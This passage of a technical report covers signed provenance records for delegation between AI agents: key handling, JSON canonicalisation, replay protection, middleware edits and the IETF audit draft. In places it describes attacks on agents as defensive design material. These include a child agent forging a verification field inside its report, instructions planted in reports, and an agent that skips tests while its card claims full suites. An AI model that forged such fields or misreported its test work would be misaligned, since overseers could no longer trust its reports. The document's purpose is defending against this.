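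child  = start_child("testing-agent", request)
edge   = record_delegation(request, child)
report = capture_bytes(child)
record = sign(key, edge, sha256(report))
send(report, record)

# Coordinator's runtime
status = verify(report, record, request)
give_to_model(report, status)
```

### Keys for children that live for seconds

A child agent may finish in twenty seconds, and a busy testing company may start thousands a day. By the time *start_child* runs, the company must have decided which key will sign for the new child.

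The simplest approach is to give child agents no keys of their own. In Liu and Yu's design, the runtime signs the record with the deployer's key and includes the child's identifier, so no keys need to be issued or revoked when a child starts or ends. But anyone who steals the deployer's key can sign as any child, and revoking it stops signing for all of them.

The company could instead use a fresh key for each child. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat an agent as a workload, a running program with its own identity. The workload generates a key and receives a credential, normally short-lived, that ties the key to this identity. If an agent signs its own records, they want it to use such a key and never a long-lived shared one. For the testing agent, this could work as follows:

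1. A supervisor program outside the child's sandbox generates a key pair.
2. The company's identity service issues a certificate that names the child and expires in ten minutes.
3. The supervisor signs the output record when the child finishes.
4. The supervisor deletes the private key.

The coordinator then needs only the identity service's public key in its register, because each record arrives with the child's certificate. A thief who copies a child's key can impersonate only that child, and only for ten minutes, so the company will seldom have to withdraw such a key. However, the identity service must be running before any child can sign, and its own key becomes the main target for theft.

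A framework can also restrict what each key may sign. *Epistemic Guard* derives five key pairs from one master secret, for different kinds of statement, such as a result that a tool verified. Its public interface has no function for signing a model's prose or untrusted tool text. This makes prose harder to mistake for a verified fact, but it also rules out a signed output record for a child agent's report such as "212 tests run, 0 failed". To allow such records and keep the protection, a framework could reserve another key for records that state only where a text came from.

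Withdrawing a long-lived key is harder because every verifier has to be notified. Liu and Yu's verifier can remove a key from its own register, but their prototype has no way to notify other verifiers and no production procedure for replacing keys. Bernstein, an open-source orchestrator for coding agents, publishes a list of its keys at a fixed web address. According to Bernstein's guide to signed agent cards, a replaced key stays on the list for 24 hours by default, since other programs may still hold an older copy of the list. This overlap is convenient for a planned replacement, but after a theft it would let the thief use the old key for up to another day unless the operator removed it sooner.

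The company will also want its genuine reports from before the theft to remain valid. A thief can backdate a forgery, so Figuera has verifiers use the time a public log accepted the receipt, though someone still has to estimate when the theft happened.

### Hashing a request written in JSON

*record_delegation* stores a hash of the request. Agents usually exchange requests and records as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and JSON allows many spellings of the same content. These two lines mean the same but have different hashes:

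```
{"tests": 212, "minutes": 4.50}
{"minutes":4.5,"tests":212}
```

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form that both sides can compute before they hash or sign anything. The main rules are:

- Leave out all spaces and line breaks between elements.
- Sort the fields of every object by name, but keep lists in their original order.
- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
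- Write most characters directly, so that the code \u20ac becomes €.
- Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

Under these rules, both lines above become the second one.

The scheme works only if both companies follow every rule. Liu and Yu's prototype sorts fields and removes spaces, but it replaces non-ASCII characters with codes. If the testing company were called Müller, a verifier that followed *RFC 8785* would produce different text and reject the prototype's genuine signature. Bernstein's code for agent cards omits some rules for unusual numbers, which matters only if a card contains such a number.

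*RFC 8785* uses JavaScript's number format, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, so even a complete implementation could round two different 128-bit nonces to the same number. A record must therefore store its nonce as a string. Some values, such as "not a number", have no canonical form, and the canonicalising program has to stop with an error if a record contains one. The testing company's runtime may produce "not a number" by dividing zero by zero when it computes the average duration of zero tests. It can avoid the error by leaving the field out.

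The canonical form also preserves invisible differences in text. Unicode can store é as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and *RFC 8785* leaves both versions unchanged by design. If a program converts one into the other in transit, the hash changes.

### A harmless change that breaks a signature

Suppose the testing company signs this shortened record, which is already in canonical form:

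```
{"created":"2026-01-14T10:42:00Z","scope":"complete","version":1}
```

The coordinator's runtime reads the record with a JSON library that recognises times and converts them into date objects. To check the signature, the runtime has to turn the record back into text. The library now writes the time with milliseconds:

```
{"created":"2026-01-14T10:42:00.000Z","scope":"complete","version":1}
```

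Both records have the same time and the correct field order, but the four extra characters change the signed bytes, so the verifier rejects a genuine record. Rundgren and colleagues describe this exact change and require programs to keep such values as strings, converting them only in a later step.

The companies could avoid the problem by transmitting the exact bytes that the testing company signed and checking the signature before reading any field. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, does this by encoding the signed content as letters and digits. Rundgren and colleagues prefer a canonical form because the signed record remains ordinary JSON, which is easier to log and document. Signing the exact bytes is probably safer between two companies with different frameworks, because they don't have to agree on how to write numbers or dates. The child's report needs no canonical form in either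 case, because the runtime can hash the report's 23 bytes directly.

### Streaming, crashes and retries

*capture_bytes* is easy when the child returns one finished message. Many model services instead send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes an addition to such services that covers the pieces with a chain of hashes. With *C*ᵢ for piece *i* and *r* for the hashes of the request as sent and as carried out, the chain is, leaving out some fixed labels:

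*H*ᵢ = SHA-256(*i*, Canon(*C*ᵢ))

chain₀ = SHA-256(*r*)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁, *H*ᵢ)

The last value depends on the request and on the content, order and number of the pieces, so one signature at the end covers the whole answer. The service can also sign intermediate values as checkpoints. If the connection then breaks, the receiver can verify everything up to the last checkpoint and can tell from the missing final signature that the answer is incomplete.

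A parent agent seldom needs any of this, because the frameworks described earlier pass on only the child's finished message, which the runtime can sign once. If a parent does read the pieces as they arrive, it should at least wait for the final signature before publishing anything.

When a child crashes, the runtime sometimes writes an answer in its place, as OpenAI's toolkit does when it returns an error message. The record should then have a different type, such as "runtime error", so that nobody attributes the message to the child. Likewise, a partial result, such as a report on the first 150 tests, may be useful, but only if the signed scope marks it as unfinished.

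Retries conflict with replay protection. Suppose the coordinator's runtime receives the report, stores its nonce, and crashes before the model reads the report. When the testing company resends the same record, the verifier rejects it as a replay. The runtime can prevent this by storing the report and the nonce in one step. If the same record arrives again for the same request, the runtime can then return the stored report instead of rejecting the record.

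Rerunning the child agent produces a new report. If one test fails intermittently, the first run may end in "1 failed" and the second in "0 failed", and both records will be valid results for the same request. An attempt number in the record would make the second run visible, but the coordinator would still need a rule for choosing between the results. Accepting whichever arrives last is a poor rule for a release.

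### When the parent is offline

In the co-signed graph, *sign* also needs the parent's signature on the finished output, so the delegation fails if the coordinator shuts down before an overnight test ends. Liu and Yu suggest that a deployment could queue these signature requests.

In this construction, the text that both companies sign includes the record's expiry time, so a record that expires in a queue has to be replaced. If the record is valid for one hour and the coordinator returns eight hours later, the testing company's runtime has to create a new one before anyone can co-sign. A longer validity period avoids this but leaves more time for a replay.

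If the software company instead runs a co-signing service, the service should check that each result came from the agent the coordinator hired before signing it, and should sign at most one result per open request. An intruder who stole the service's key or broke into it could approve hirings that never happened, so the service needs as much protection as the runtime's own key.

The coordinator may not have to wait for the co-signature, because it already knows whom it hired. The co-signature is for customers and investigators who ask later. The coordinator could therefore use the report as soon as the testing company's own signature passes verification, and the service could complete the record afterwards. Liu and Yu's verifier doesn't allow this because it requires both signatures from the start, but outsiders would end up with the same evidence.

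### Middleware that edits the text

Between *send* and *verify*, the report may pass through middleware, programs that sit between the two runtimes. Guan mentions gateways that fill in default settings, insert policy instructions, redact parts of an answer, collect a stream into one message, or re-encode it. Trimming even a line break from the end of the report changes the report's hash. The runtime can also change the text. Anthropic's scan for imitated tags adds backslashes to some child messages, so a hash of the text that the parent's model reads may not match the one the child's deployer signed.

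Doing the steps in the right order solves much of this problem. The testing company should run its own filters before it signs the report, and the software company should verify the report before filtering it. The software company should also keep the original bytes, since an auditor can't check the signature against an edited copy. This doesn't solve the problem for programs between the two companies, such as a marketplace that passes messages on.

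Guan lets the client choose whether a request's hash covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last option also records which of the named fields were absent. If the coordinator's request has no *skip_tests* field and the hash records its absence, a gateway can't add one without detection.

A trusted intermediary that edits an answer signs a transform receipt with the hash of the text before and after the edit. The coordinator can then trace a redacted report back to the version the testing company signed. Guan points out that such a receipt doesn't establish that an edit was correct or reasonable. A trusted gateway that changed "9 failed" to "0 failed" could issue a valid receipt, although an investigator would know where the text had changed. In a stream, even joining two pieces breaks the hash chain, so an edited stream can have a signature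 on the complete answer but no checkpoints along the way.

### Replay with several verifiers

A large software company may run several copies of the coordinator's runtime. If these copies keep separate lists of used nonces, as Liu and Yu's verifiers do, one copy can accept a report that another has already accepted.

One solution is a shared database with a single operation that inserts a nonce and fails if the nonce is already there. Two verifiers then can't both accept the same record, even at the same instant. The database can delete a nonce once its record expires, because verifiers reject expired records anyway. If records are valid for an hour and 1,000 reports arrive each second, it holds 3.6 million nonces, which take only about 58 megabytes before overhead. However, every check now depends on a database that can fail. If verifiers keep accepting records while it is down, an intruder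 can replay reports.

The task reference offers an orchestrator a simpler method, because the company running it already has to track open requests. The company can mark a request as answered when it accepts a report and refuse any later report for that request, or it can send every answer to the verifier that issued the request. Either way, it needs one reliable list of open requests and may not need a separate list of nonces. Agents that accept unsolicited messages can't use this method.

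### Showing the result to the parent's model

The runtime has to verify signatures, because a language model can't reliably check them and shouldn't hold keys. The model still needs to know the result to weigh the child agent's report. Basu's runtime gives the model each tool's output with the identifier of its signed receipt, which the model can cite but can't forge.

For the test report, the runtime could build this message:

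```
{
  "origin_check": "passed",
  "released_by": "testing company",
  "content": "212 tests run, 0 failed"
}
```

The child controls only the content field. The runtime must build the message with a JSON library, not by joining strings. If the child's text contains a quotation mark followed by a fake *origin_check* field, the library escapes the quotation mark, so the fake field stays inside the content.

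This gives programs a field that the child can't write. It protects the model less reliably, because the model receives the whole message as text and might still mistake an imitation inside the content for the real field. The runtime can help by putting a random string before and after the child's text. If it chooses the string after the child has finished, the child can't use it to fake an early end to its text. Even so, the program that publishes version 4.2 should read the status from the runtime, not from anything the model writes.

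The field's name matters too. A model that reads "verified" may conclude that the tests passed, whereas "origin_check" describes what the runtime established.

### What to do when a check fails

Rundgren and colleagues require an application to abort the operation if the signature or an earlier check fails. That is the right default for publishing software. But some failures in the coordinator's runtime will have innocent causes, and staff who receive false alarms every day will probably switch the checks off.

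| Failure | Possible innocent cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No record arrived | The testing company runs older software | Stop if this company normally signs; otherwise continue with a warning for low-risk work |
| The hash doesn't match | A gateway reformatted the report | Fetch the original bytes once more, then stop |
| The key is unknown | The company replaced its key yesterday | Update the register from a trusted source once, then stop |
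| The key has been withdrawn | None that the runtime can judge | Stop and alert a person |
| The record has expired | The report waited in a queue | Request a new record, or a new test if the program may have changed |
| The nonce is already in the list | The network delivered the report twice | Return the stored report if everything matches; otherwise stop |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong. If the coordinator accepts unsigned reports from a company that normally signs, an intruder can delete the record and change the text. Guan's design lets a client mark the signed attachment as required, and a service that can't supply it should return an error. The coordinator also has to enforce this rule itself, since an intruder could strip the attachment after the service sends it.

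If the runtime stops, it should withhold the rejected report from the model and pass on only the reason for the rejection, because a warning above the text might not stop the model from following an instruction planted in it. Continuing with a warning may be acceptable for a summary of customer complaints, because a person can read the summary before anyone acts on it. Strict checking also lets an intruder who can damage messages, but not forge them, hold up every release.

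Stopping the agents doesn't repair a log that is already broken, so a broken log calls for a different response. Bernstein's *Regulator-class lineage (schema v2)* describes a maintenance job that rechecks stored records. If a check fails, the job records the failure and alerts the operator, but does not block further work. According to Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, operators should copy the damaged log, compare it with any copy held elsewhere, and start a new one. They should not recompute the hashes, since that would destroy the evidence. The document also notes that the damage can be harmless, as when someone kills the process and leaves the last line incomplete.

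### Private text and duties to delete it

Test reports contain little private information, but a child agent that summarises complaints handles names, addresses and perhaps medical details. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend allowing a public log to hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under the company's control. They leave rules for redaction and retention to later work.

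To stop outsiders from guessing a short text and checking the guess against its hash, the runtime can add a long random value, called a salt:

*commitment* = SHA-256(*salt*, *text*)

The company stores the salt with the text and gives both to anyone who is entitled to check the record.

Salting the commitments also helps when a customer has a right to have a complaint deleted. The company can't remove an entry from the middle of a hash-linked log without breaking the links, but it can delete the text and the salt. The remaining commitment then reveals practically nothing about the text. It also can't serve as evidence of what the text said, because nobody can compare the two any more. A company with duties both to delete and to keep evidence has to decide which applies to each kind of record before it starts logging. Salting doesn't settle the legal question of whether the remaining commitment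 still counts as personal data.

Even if the text stays secret, the rest of the record can reveal a lot. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a log entry shows that an interaction took place and when. A tracing identifier that follows a task from company to company can reveal the job's approximate size, which agents took part earlier and how they divided the work. If the software company doesn't want a subcontractor to know this, it could replace the identifier with a meaningless one before the task leaves its systems and keep the list that connects the two.

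In Figuera's system, the service encrypts each receipt with the owner's public key, which it takes from the signed access token the agent presents, so the agent can't substitute another key. An owner who loses the private key can't read any past receipts, and the first version offers no way to recover the key. Each receipt also has an unencrypted hash of the access token, which the owner uses to search the log. Anyone else who reads the log can use the hash to tell which receipts belong to the same token.

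### Who pays and who benefits

The testing company would have to manage keys, store records and answer questions about failed checks, while the coordinator's company and its customers would get most of the benefit. The testing company would also be creating evidence that makes it harder to deny having released a false report. The services in Figuera's system have equally little reason to issue receipts.

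Some signers do benefit from signing. Guan cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the services they tested failed a check of the model's identity. A vendor whose imitators sell something worse has a good reason to sign its answers, and a careful testing company with careless competitors has a similar reason to sign. A provider paid per call, as in the TokenProv billing protocol, can use signed records to claim payment.

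If the signer gains nothing from signing, the buyer has to ask for it. The software company can require signed reports in its contract and pay for them as part of the contract price. This is probably the most realistic route for the release example, because the two companies already have a contract and only one of them has to insist. It is less promising for an agent that finds a new child through a public directory and uses it once.

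Framework developers face a weaker version of the same problem, because the code they would write and maintain mainly helps their users' customers. Some do it anyway, as with Bernstein, which one person maintained without funding in May 2026, according to its package page. That suggests a first version can be built without much money, but a company that needs to check records in ten years might worry about who will maintain the software.

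### Bernstein's message receipts

Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a receipt for every A2A message that an installation sends or receives. The following account relies on the project's own documentation, not on independent tests. Each receipt has four main parts:

- a hash that covers the task's identifier, the direction of the message, the state of the task, a sequence number and the hash of the message body
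- the fingerprint of the other agent's public key
- the task's identifier
- the hash of an entry in the installation's log

The installation signs the receipt with its own key and copies the hashes into its audit log. Neither the receipt nor the log contains the message body. A command then recomputes the hashes for a whole task, checks the signatures and confirms that the log has an entry for every message. It returns 0 if everything matches and 1 if a receipt is missing or altered, so the software company's publishing program could stop on a 1.

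Before accepting a task from another agent, Bernstein checks that agent's signed card, which lists the tools it offers and the policies it follows. It rejects the task if the signature is invalid or expired, the sender doesn't match the card, the key isn't on the operator's list, or the policies are too lax, and it gives a separate reason for each case. Bernstein's *A2A capability cards and lineage interop* has operators exchange key fingerprints through another channel, because a card that contains its own key doesn't prove who owns it. Each accepted task gets a separate working copy of the code, so two outside agents can't overwrite each other's files.

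These are sensible answers to several of the obstacles above, but the receipts give weaker evidence of origin than their name suggests. Suppose the coordinator runs on Bernstein and receives "212 tests run, 0 failed". The receipt has the signature of the coordinator's own installation, not the testing company's. According to the documentation, an operator can prove from the log that a call between agents took place, but to a sceptical outsider the receipt proves only that the software company recorded such a call. The company could have invented the message, since the fingerprint of the testing company's key is not secret. If both companies ran Bernstein and kept the message, an investigator could compare their receipts, which would be much better evidence.

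Including the public key in each receipt creates a similar weakness, because an intruder can change a receipt, sign it with a new key and insert that key. The log should expose this if the intruder can't also rewrite it, but checking the log requires the secret key that also creates its entries, which can't safely be given to an outsider. Bernstein's *Standard verifiable audit receipts* addresses part of the problem with an export that auditors can check using common tools and no secret, and advises them to obtain the public key separately.

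When Bernstein passes a task to another organisation, it can send part of its log with a hash of the entries. An intruder who changes the entries on the way can also replace the hash, so the hash alone doesn't prevent tampering, although the documentation says it does. The receiver stores the hash in its own log, which helps to settle later what it received.

| Obstacle | What Bernstein provides | What it leaves open |
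|---|---|---|
| Keys | One signing key per installation, so short-lived children need none | The adapter for hardware-protected keys is an unfinished stub that operators must complete |
| Exact bytes | A hash of each message body | Someone has to keep the exact body elsewhere |
| Order and retries | A sequence number and a fixed set of task states | No rule for choosing between two valid results |
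| Replay | An expiry time on each agent's card | No shared list of nonces for message receipts |
| Parent's approval | The operator's list of trusted agents | No co-signature on a particular result |
| Privacy | No message text in receipts | Other audit entries can contain text, such as the full command that an agent tried to run |

Replacing the audit log's key is awkward. The log uses a single secret key, which Bernstein reads from a file at startup because a request to a key service for every entry would slow down logging. To change the key, the operator has to stop the orchestrator, archive the log with its old key, and start a new log. The documentation recommends doing this about once a year, after a compromise, or when staff change.

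This design is already useful to a company that mainly wants to know whether someone has altered its own records. In the release example, the testing company's runtime would also need to sign its receipt for the outgoing report and send both together. The coordinator could then check the signature against a key it already trusts, provided its own framework can read the receipt.

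## Agreeing on a record format between organisations

When several companies handle a task, each sees only its own part of the trace. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without records that connect the request to the booking, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

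All three companies may keep good logs and still be unable to combine them. In the release example, the testing company might log "job 8841: pass" while the software company logs "tool call 17: completed". An investigator can match the two entries only if they share an identifier. To check a signature, the coordinator's runtime also needs a definition of which bytes the testing company signed, the meaning of each field and the location of the key.

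Two companies can settle these details in their contract, but ten companies that all work with one another would need 45 such agreements. An agent that finds a new child agent in a public directory can't wait for anyone to negotiate one. A shared format would let any company's software check any other company's records.

### What A2A and MCP authenticate

The protocols that carry messages between agents would be a natural place for such a format. A2A connects agents with other agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents with tools and data. Both can authenticate the parties to a call, but neither defines a signature for the result.

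| What a program might check | A2A 1.0 | MCP, specification of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The connection | An encrypted web connection, whose certificate identifies the server | The same for a remote server; a tool on the same machine can do without |
| The caller | Credentials sent with each request, of a kind that the remote agent's card names | Optional; a remote server that requires authorisation expects an OAuth token |
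| The description | The publisher may sign the agent card | No signature on the descriptions of tools |
| The result | No signature field | No signature field |

An agent card is a small file that one agent reads before it contacts another. As AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* explains, it contains the agent's name, capabilities and skills, and the authentication it requires. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

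Once an A2A connection closes, the software company therefore has no signed copy of the test report to show a customer. The two companies could agree to put a signature in the free field that A2A results have for extra data, but a third company's software wouldn't look for it there.

### What a signed agent card proves

The card is the one item in the table that a publisher can sign under either protocol, and it is easy to overestimate what this signature covers. An intruder who breaks into the place where the testing company stores its card could replace it with one that sends the coordinator's requests to another server. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a way to detect this, using Sigstore, a signing service that software projects already use:

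1. The testing company's build service proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority.
2. The authority issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new signing key to this build process.
3. The build service signs the card together with a note of the source repository and the exact version of the source code that the card came from.
4. A public, append-only log records the signature, the certificate and the note.
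5. The build service discards the private key.

Before other agents see the card, a program on the receiving side checks the signature, the log entry and the expected repository. Red Hat also checks the running agent separately to confirm that the card matches the program serving it. Both checks are needed because an old card from a genuine build could pass the Sigstore check even if an impostor were serving it.

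Both checks can pass for an agent that skips half the tests, even if its card claims that it runs complete test suites. Red Hat acknowledges that neither check establishes whether an agent has the skills on its card. The checks also can't cover the agent's reports, because the build service signed the card before the coordinator had asked for anything. The card is equally valid whether the agent reports "0 failed" or "9 failed". To prove what the agent said, the testing company's runtime has to sign the answer after the agent has written it.

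Red Hat's program also accepts cards without a Sigstore signature, even when enforcement is on, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. Until every team has done so, an intruder who can replace a card can presumably avoid the check by leaving out the signature. Red Hat describes the work as still in development and not part of a supported product.

### Advice to sign the messages themselves

Published security guidance already asks for more than signed cards. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* starts from the fact that an encrypted connection protects a message only while it travels, and not while it waits in a queue. AWS therefore advises customers to do the following:

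- Sign each message through a key service and attach the signature to the message.
- Verify the signature before acting on the message, and reject the message if the check fails.
- Use a different key for each trust zone (roughly what this report calls a trust domain), so that a stolen key affects only one zone.
- Set alarms for odd uses of keys, such as a signature from an agent that should only be verifying.

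AWS recommends signatures for messages that cross a trust boundary, pass through an intermediary or carry sensitive data, even if the agents already use A2A. For two agents that communicate directly within one trust zone, it considers an encrypted and authenticated connection usually enough. On AWS's five-level maturity scale, a system that relies on encrypted connections alone is at the lowest level, and signed messages appear at level three.

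AWS sells the key service it recommends, but its argument about queues holds for any vendor's keys. However, AWS's steps include no nonce, expiry time or task reference, so they don't prevent replay.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. One of the ten risks is insecure communication between agents, and the suggested defences include signing messages and using nonces and timestamps to stop replays. Like AWS, OWASP tells developers what to protect but leaves the format to them, so two companies could both follow the advice and still be unable to read each other's signatures.

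### The record types in the IETF draft

Kühlewind and Birkholz come closer to a common format. Version 01 of their draft, from September 2026, proposes four types of audit record.

| Record type | What it captures | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | The release manager's instruction, the coordinator's request and the one-line report |
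| Action | A call to a tool or service, recorded where it took effect | The test server's run of the tests |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | The coordinator lets the testing agent run tests |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, with the state before and after and the cause | The release manager's approval adds the right to publish |

With suitable signatures, these types could provide evidence of origin, authorisation and execution, but none of them is designed to show influence. A record can point to the event that prompted it, so the record of the release note could point to the test report, but this wouldn't establish that the report influenced the note.

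An audit context, a set of identifiers sent with each request, links the records of different companies. It contains an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the previous event, the party now acting, the party it acts for, and a list of earlier actors. The coordinator's runtime could send the context in the headers of a web request or inside an access token, and every participant would copy it into its own records. The web standard W3C Trace Context already passes on the first two items. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to extend it with identity, delegation and permissions.

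This arrangement needs no central party to match records, but it depends on everyone passing the context on. If the testing company's software drops the job identifier, the company's records remain genuine, but an investigator would have to work out from times and names which release they belong to. The list of actors in the context is meant only for tracing, and the protected version of the chain stays in the OAuth token's *act* field.

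### A delegation record for the release

The draft includes a sample delegation record in which one agent allows another to send email for half an hour. The record's fields map easily to the release.

| Field | Sample in the draft | For the release |
|---|---|---|
| *event_id* | del-789 | del-042 |
| *trace_id* | trace-abc | release-4.2 |
| *parent_id* | act-456, an earlier action | int-001, the release manager's instruction |
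| *timestamp* | 14 May 2026, 10:01 UTC | 14 January 2026, 10:30 UTC |
| *type* | delegation | delegation |
| *delegator* | agent-42 | coordinator |
| *delegatee* | agent-sub-1 | testing-agent |
| *scope* | email.send | tests.run |
| *constraints* | Expires at 10:30 | Expires at 11:30 |

The completed record shows that the coordinator gave the testing agent permission to run tests that morning. It doesn't show which tests or which program, since *tests.run* covers version 4.1 as well as version 4.2. The text of the request belongs in an interaction record, and the delegation record has no hash linking the two. The delegation record also has no field for the testing company's agreement or for a hash of the report. Liu and Yu's co-signed edge includes both, so it would be more useful in a dispute over whether this report came from this hiring.

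Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names placeholders, so a later version could add such hashes. Their requirements are more settled. No participant may remove or reorder earlier actors, and when authority passes between companies, the record must be detailed enough for either one to understand it without access to the other's systems.

### Separate storage, attestation and a log

In the draft, the participants send their records to an audit store that is separate from the agent, because an agent's record of itself won't settle a dispute with an outsider. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't fully trust the store either, so they expect auditors to compare its records with those of the services the agent called, and to rely on an outside log for important actions.

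A company that doesn't want an outside store can run its own and exchange records with its partners. In the release example, the testing company would send its records to the software company over the connection that carries the report. Each company would then hold a copy that the other can't edit. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this requires more trust in each operator than an independent store would, because the same company runs the agent and its store.

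Two further protections are optional. One is attestation, which ties a record to the environment that produced it. If the environment can't supply such evidence, the record can state that it is missing, which is itself useful to an auditor. The other is a transparency log that follows SCITT, an IETF architecture for logs of signed statements about software and other goods. SCITT works like this:

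1. The issuer signs a statement, for example that the testing agent released a report with a certain hash.
2. The log's operator checks the statement against its rules, such as who may register statements.
3. The operator adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt.
4. The issuer passes on the statement and the receipt together, and the recipient can check both.

If the testing company registered its report in January, it couldn't plausibly deny in March that the report existed.

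The draft is still inconsistent about whether the log is optional. The overview allows a system to use attestation, the log, both or neither, but a later passage calls for registering important records with a log before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows. Two developers could read this differently and build systems that don't accept each other's records.

The draft also covers only checks after the fact. An auditor could use the records to reconstruct what happened to version 4.2, but using them to block the release is out of scope. The coordinator's runtime would still need its own rules for accepting or rejecting a report when it arrives. Kühlewind and Birkholz list three cases that their design doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among all the operators, and a model whose aims differ from its user's.

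### From a declined request to a session in November

The IETF usually holds a discussion session before it sets up a working group on a new subject. Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft requested one in May, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), and expected about 100 people. The IETF marked the request "declined" on 6 July, with no reason in the public history. Later that month it held a session in Vienna on a related subject, protocols for communication between agents (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026).

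The auditing session took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The 90-minute agenda allotted 15 minutes to three use cases (end users, cloud services in companies, and audio and text), 30 minutes to an open discussion of the scope and charter, and 10 minutes to questions for the participants. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions, so the purpose was to decide whether the problem deserved a working group, not to choose a record format.

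It is unclear whether the participants supported a working group. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, looked back on the meeting in December and raised concerns that a charter would have to address. She thinks the most compelling reason to identify an agent is to settle liability when something goes wrong, but other purposes call for different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all. She also worries that shared identifiers would let services connect a person's activities.

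For now, the draft is the work of two individuals and has no formal standing in the IETF. It expires in March 2027 unless they update it. Even with a working group, a finished standard could take years. The SCITT architecture, which the draft relies on, was still a draft in October 2025, at revision 22.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires protected records

A legal duty might lead companies to agree sooner, and the EU AI Act contains a duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let organisations that use the system follow its operation.

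Article 12 doesn't require signatures, hashes or any other protection against tampering, and it doesn't prescribe a format for exchanging logs between companies. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. A regulator could perhaps read Article 15 as covering the logs, but it doesn't say so explicitly. An ordinary log file could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12, even if its owner could edit it without leaving a trace.

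The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, which would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that tests ordinary software. The EU has postponed these rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

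### Combining existing standards or writing a new one

There is no finished standard or legal requirement, and developers disagree about how much they need to invent. NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as describing a community divided between evolution and revolution, with more people favouring evolution, which here means building on what exists.

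Kühlewind's request is to build mostly on existing standards. OAuth would handle delegation, SCITT the log, RATS attestation, and WIMSE the identities of running programs. These would need some extensions, such as a header for the audit context, but only the data model for the records would be entirely new. The advantage is that many companies already run much of this software, and security researchers have had years to find its flaws.

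A commercial product suggests that the parts can work together. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a gateway that combines OAuth token exchange, a company's existing policy software and a transparency log with independent witnesses. Traefik reports that it tested the whole token exchange with two identity systems. These are the vendor's own claims. The product covers what passes through the gateway, and Traefik notes that a full investigation also needs the application's records of what resulted. For the release, the gateway could show that the coordinator had permission to call the testing agent, but somebody would still have to preserve and sign the report.

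The case for a new standard starts from gaps like this one. Existing identity standards were designed to control access, so they specify who may make a request but little about the answer. They also don't cover every agent. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposed charter, asked for guidance on chains in which some hops use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. If the testing company's subcontractor accepts only an API key, a chain built from OAuth tokens stops at the testing company.

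Several groups have therefore designed new formats, including *HDP*. In April 2026, a W3C community group was shown another, MCPI, a framework for agent identity, delegation and accountability (W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026)). A new format can fit agents better, but several competing ones would again leave organisations without a shared format. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* attributes the poor performance of digital credentials across borders to fragmented standards.

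The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the proposal to reuse existing standards also includes a new record format, and Liu and Yu's new record uses ordinary hashes and signatures. Combining existing parts is probably better for keys, permissions and logs. Companies still have to agree on a fairly small set of details, namely the fields of an output record, the exact bytes the signature covers, and how a record refers to the request. They could express these as a new predicate in the in-toto statement format, which software builds already use.

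Even small agreements, such as what an identifier refers to, can be difficult. Flanagan reports that a joint session of two IETF groups at the November meeting discussed how loosely people use OAuth's client identifiers, which may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. An output record for the testing agent needs to distinguish the two. If a fault affected only one copy, the software company would want to discard that copy's reports and keep the rest, which it can do only if both companies mean the same thing by the identifier.
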